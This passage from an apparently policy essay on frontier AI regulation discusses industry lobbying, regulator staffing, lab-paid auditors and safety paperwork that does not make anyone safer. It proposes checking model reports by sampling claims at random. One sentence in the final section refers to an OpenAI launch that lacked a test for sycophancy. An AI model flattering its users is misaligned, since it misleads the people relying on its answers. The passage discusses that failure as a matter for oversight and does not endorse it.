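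Large companies can also use their influence to weaken rules. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, criticized a draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated to lawmakers. He thought it was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would arguably make it legally harder to stop a dangerous release than under current law. Exempting small firms does not address this influence.

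### Who would do the reviewing

A regulator needs people who understand frontier models, but the labs can pay them far more. The EU chapter supports expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. It praises the UK's AI Security Institute for recruiting specialists from leading labs by paying more and hiring much faster, and says the Commission should do the same.

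Fees can pay for some of this expertise, as they do at the FDA. The MONITOR and FRONTIER Acts would instead rely on independent verification organizations. This would spread the work, but a tester that a lab chooses and pays has a reason to be lenient. The regulator could assign testers to labs and repeat a sample of their tests.

Demand for such testers is already growing. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. If few people can do the work well, the quality of the audits may fall just as companies begin to depend on them.

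### Paperwork without safety

New duties can produce more documents without making anyone safer. The RAF's Nimrod aircraft had a safety case before one caught fire in flight in 2006, killing all 14 people on board, and companies with full design records still recall medical devices. AI safety frameworks have the same weakness when the company that has to follow the rules also writes them.

The device record is useful when someone can use it to find a fault and has the authority to act. A traceability table would have shown OpenAI that it had no test for sycophancy, but only if someone had read the table before the launch. A regulator could check for such gaps by choosing ten claims at random from a model report and giving the developer a week to produce the evidence for each. If one claim in five lacked support, the sample would have an 89% chance of including at least one unsupported claim.
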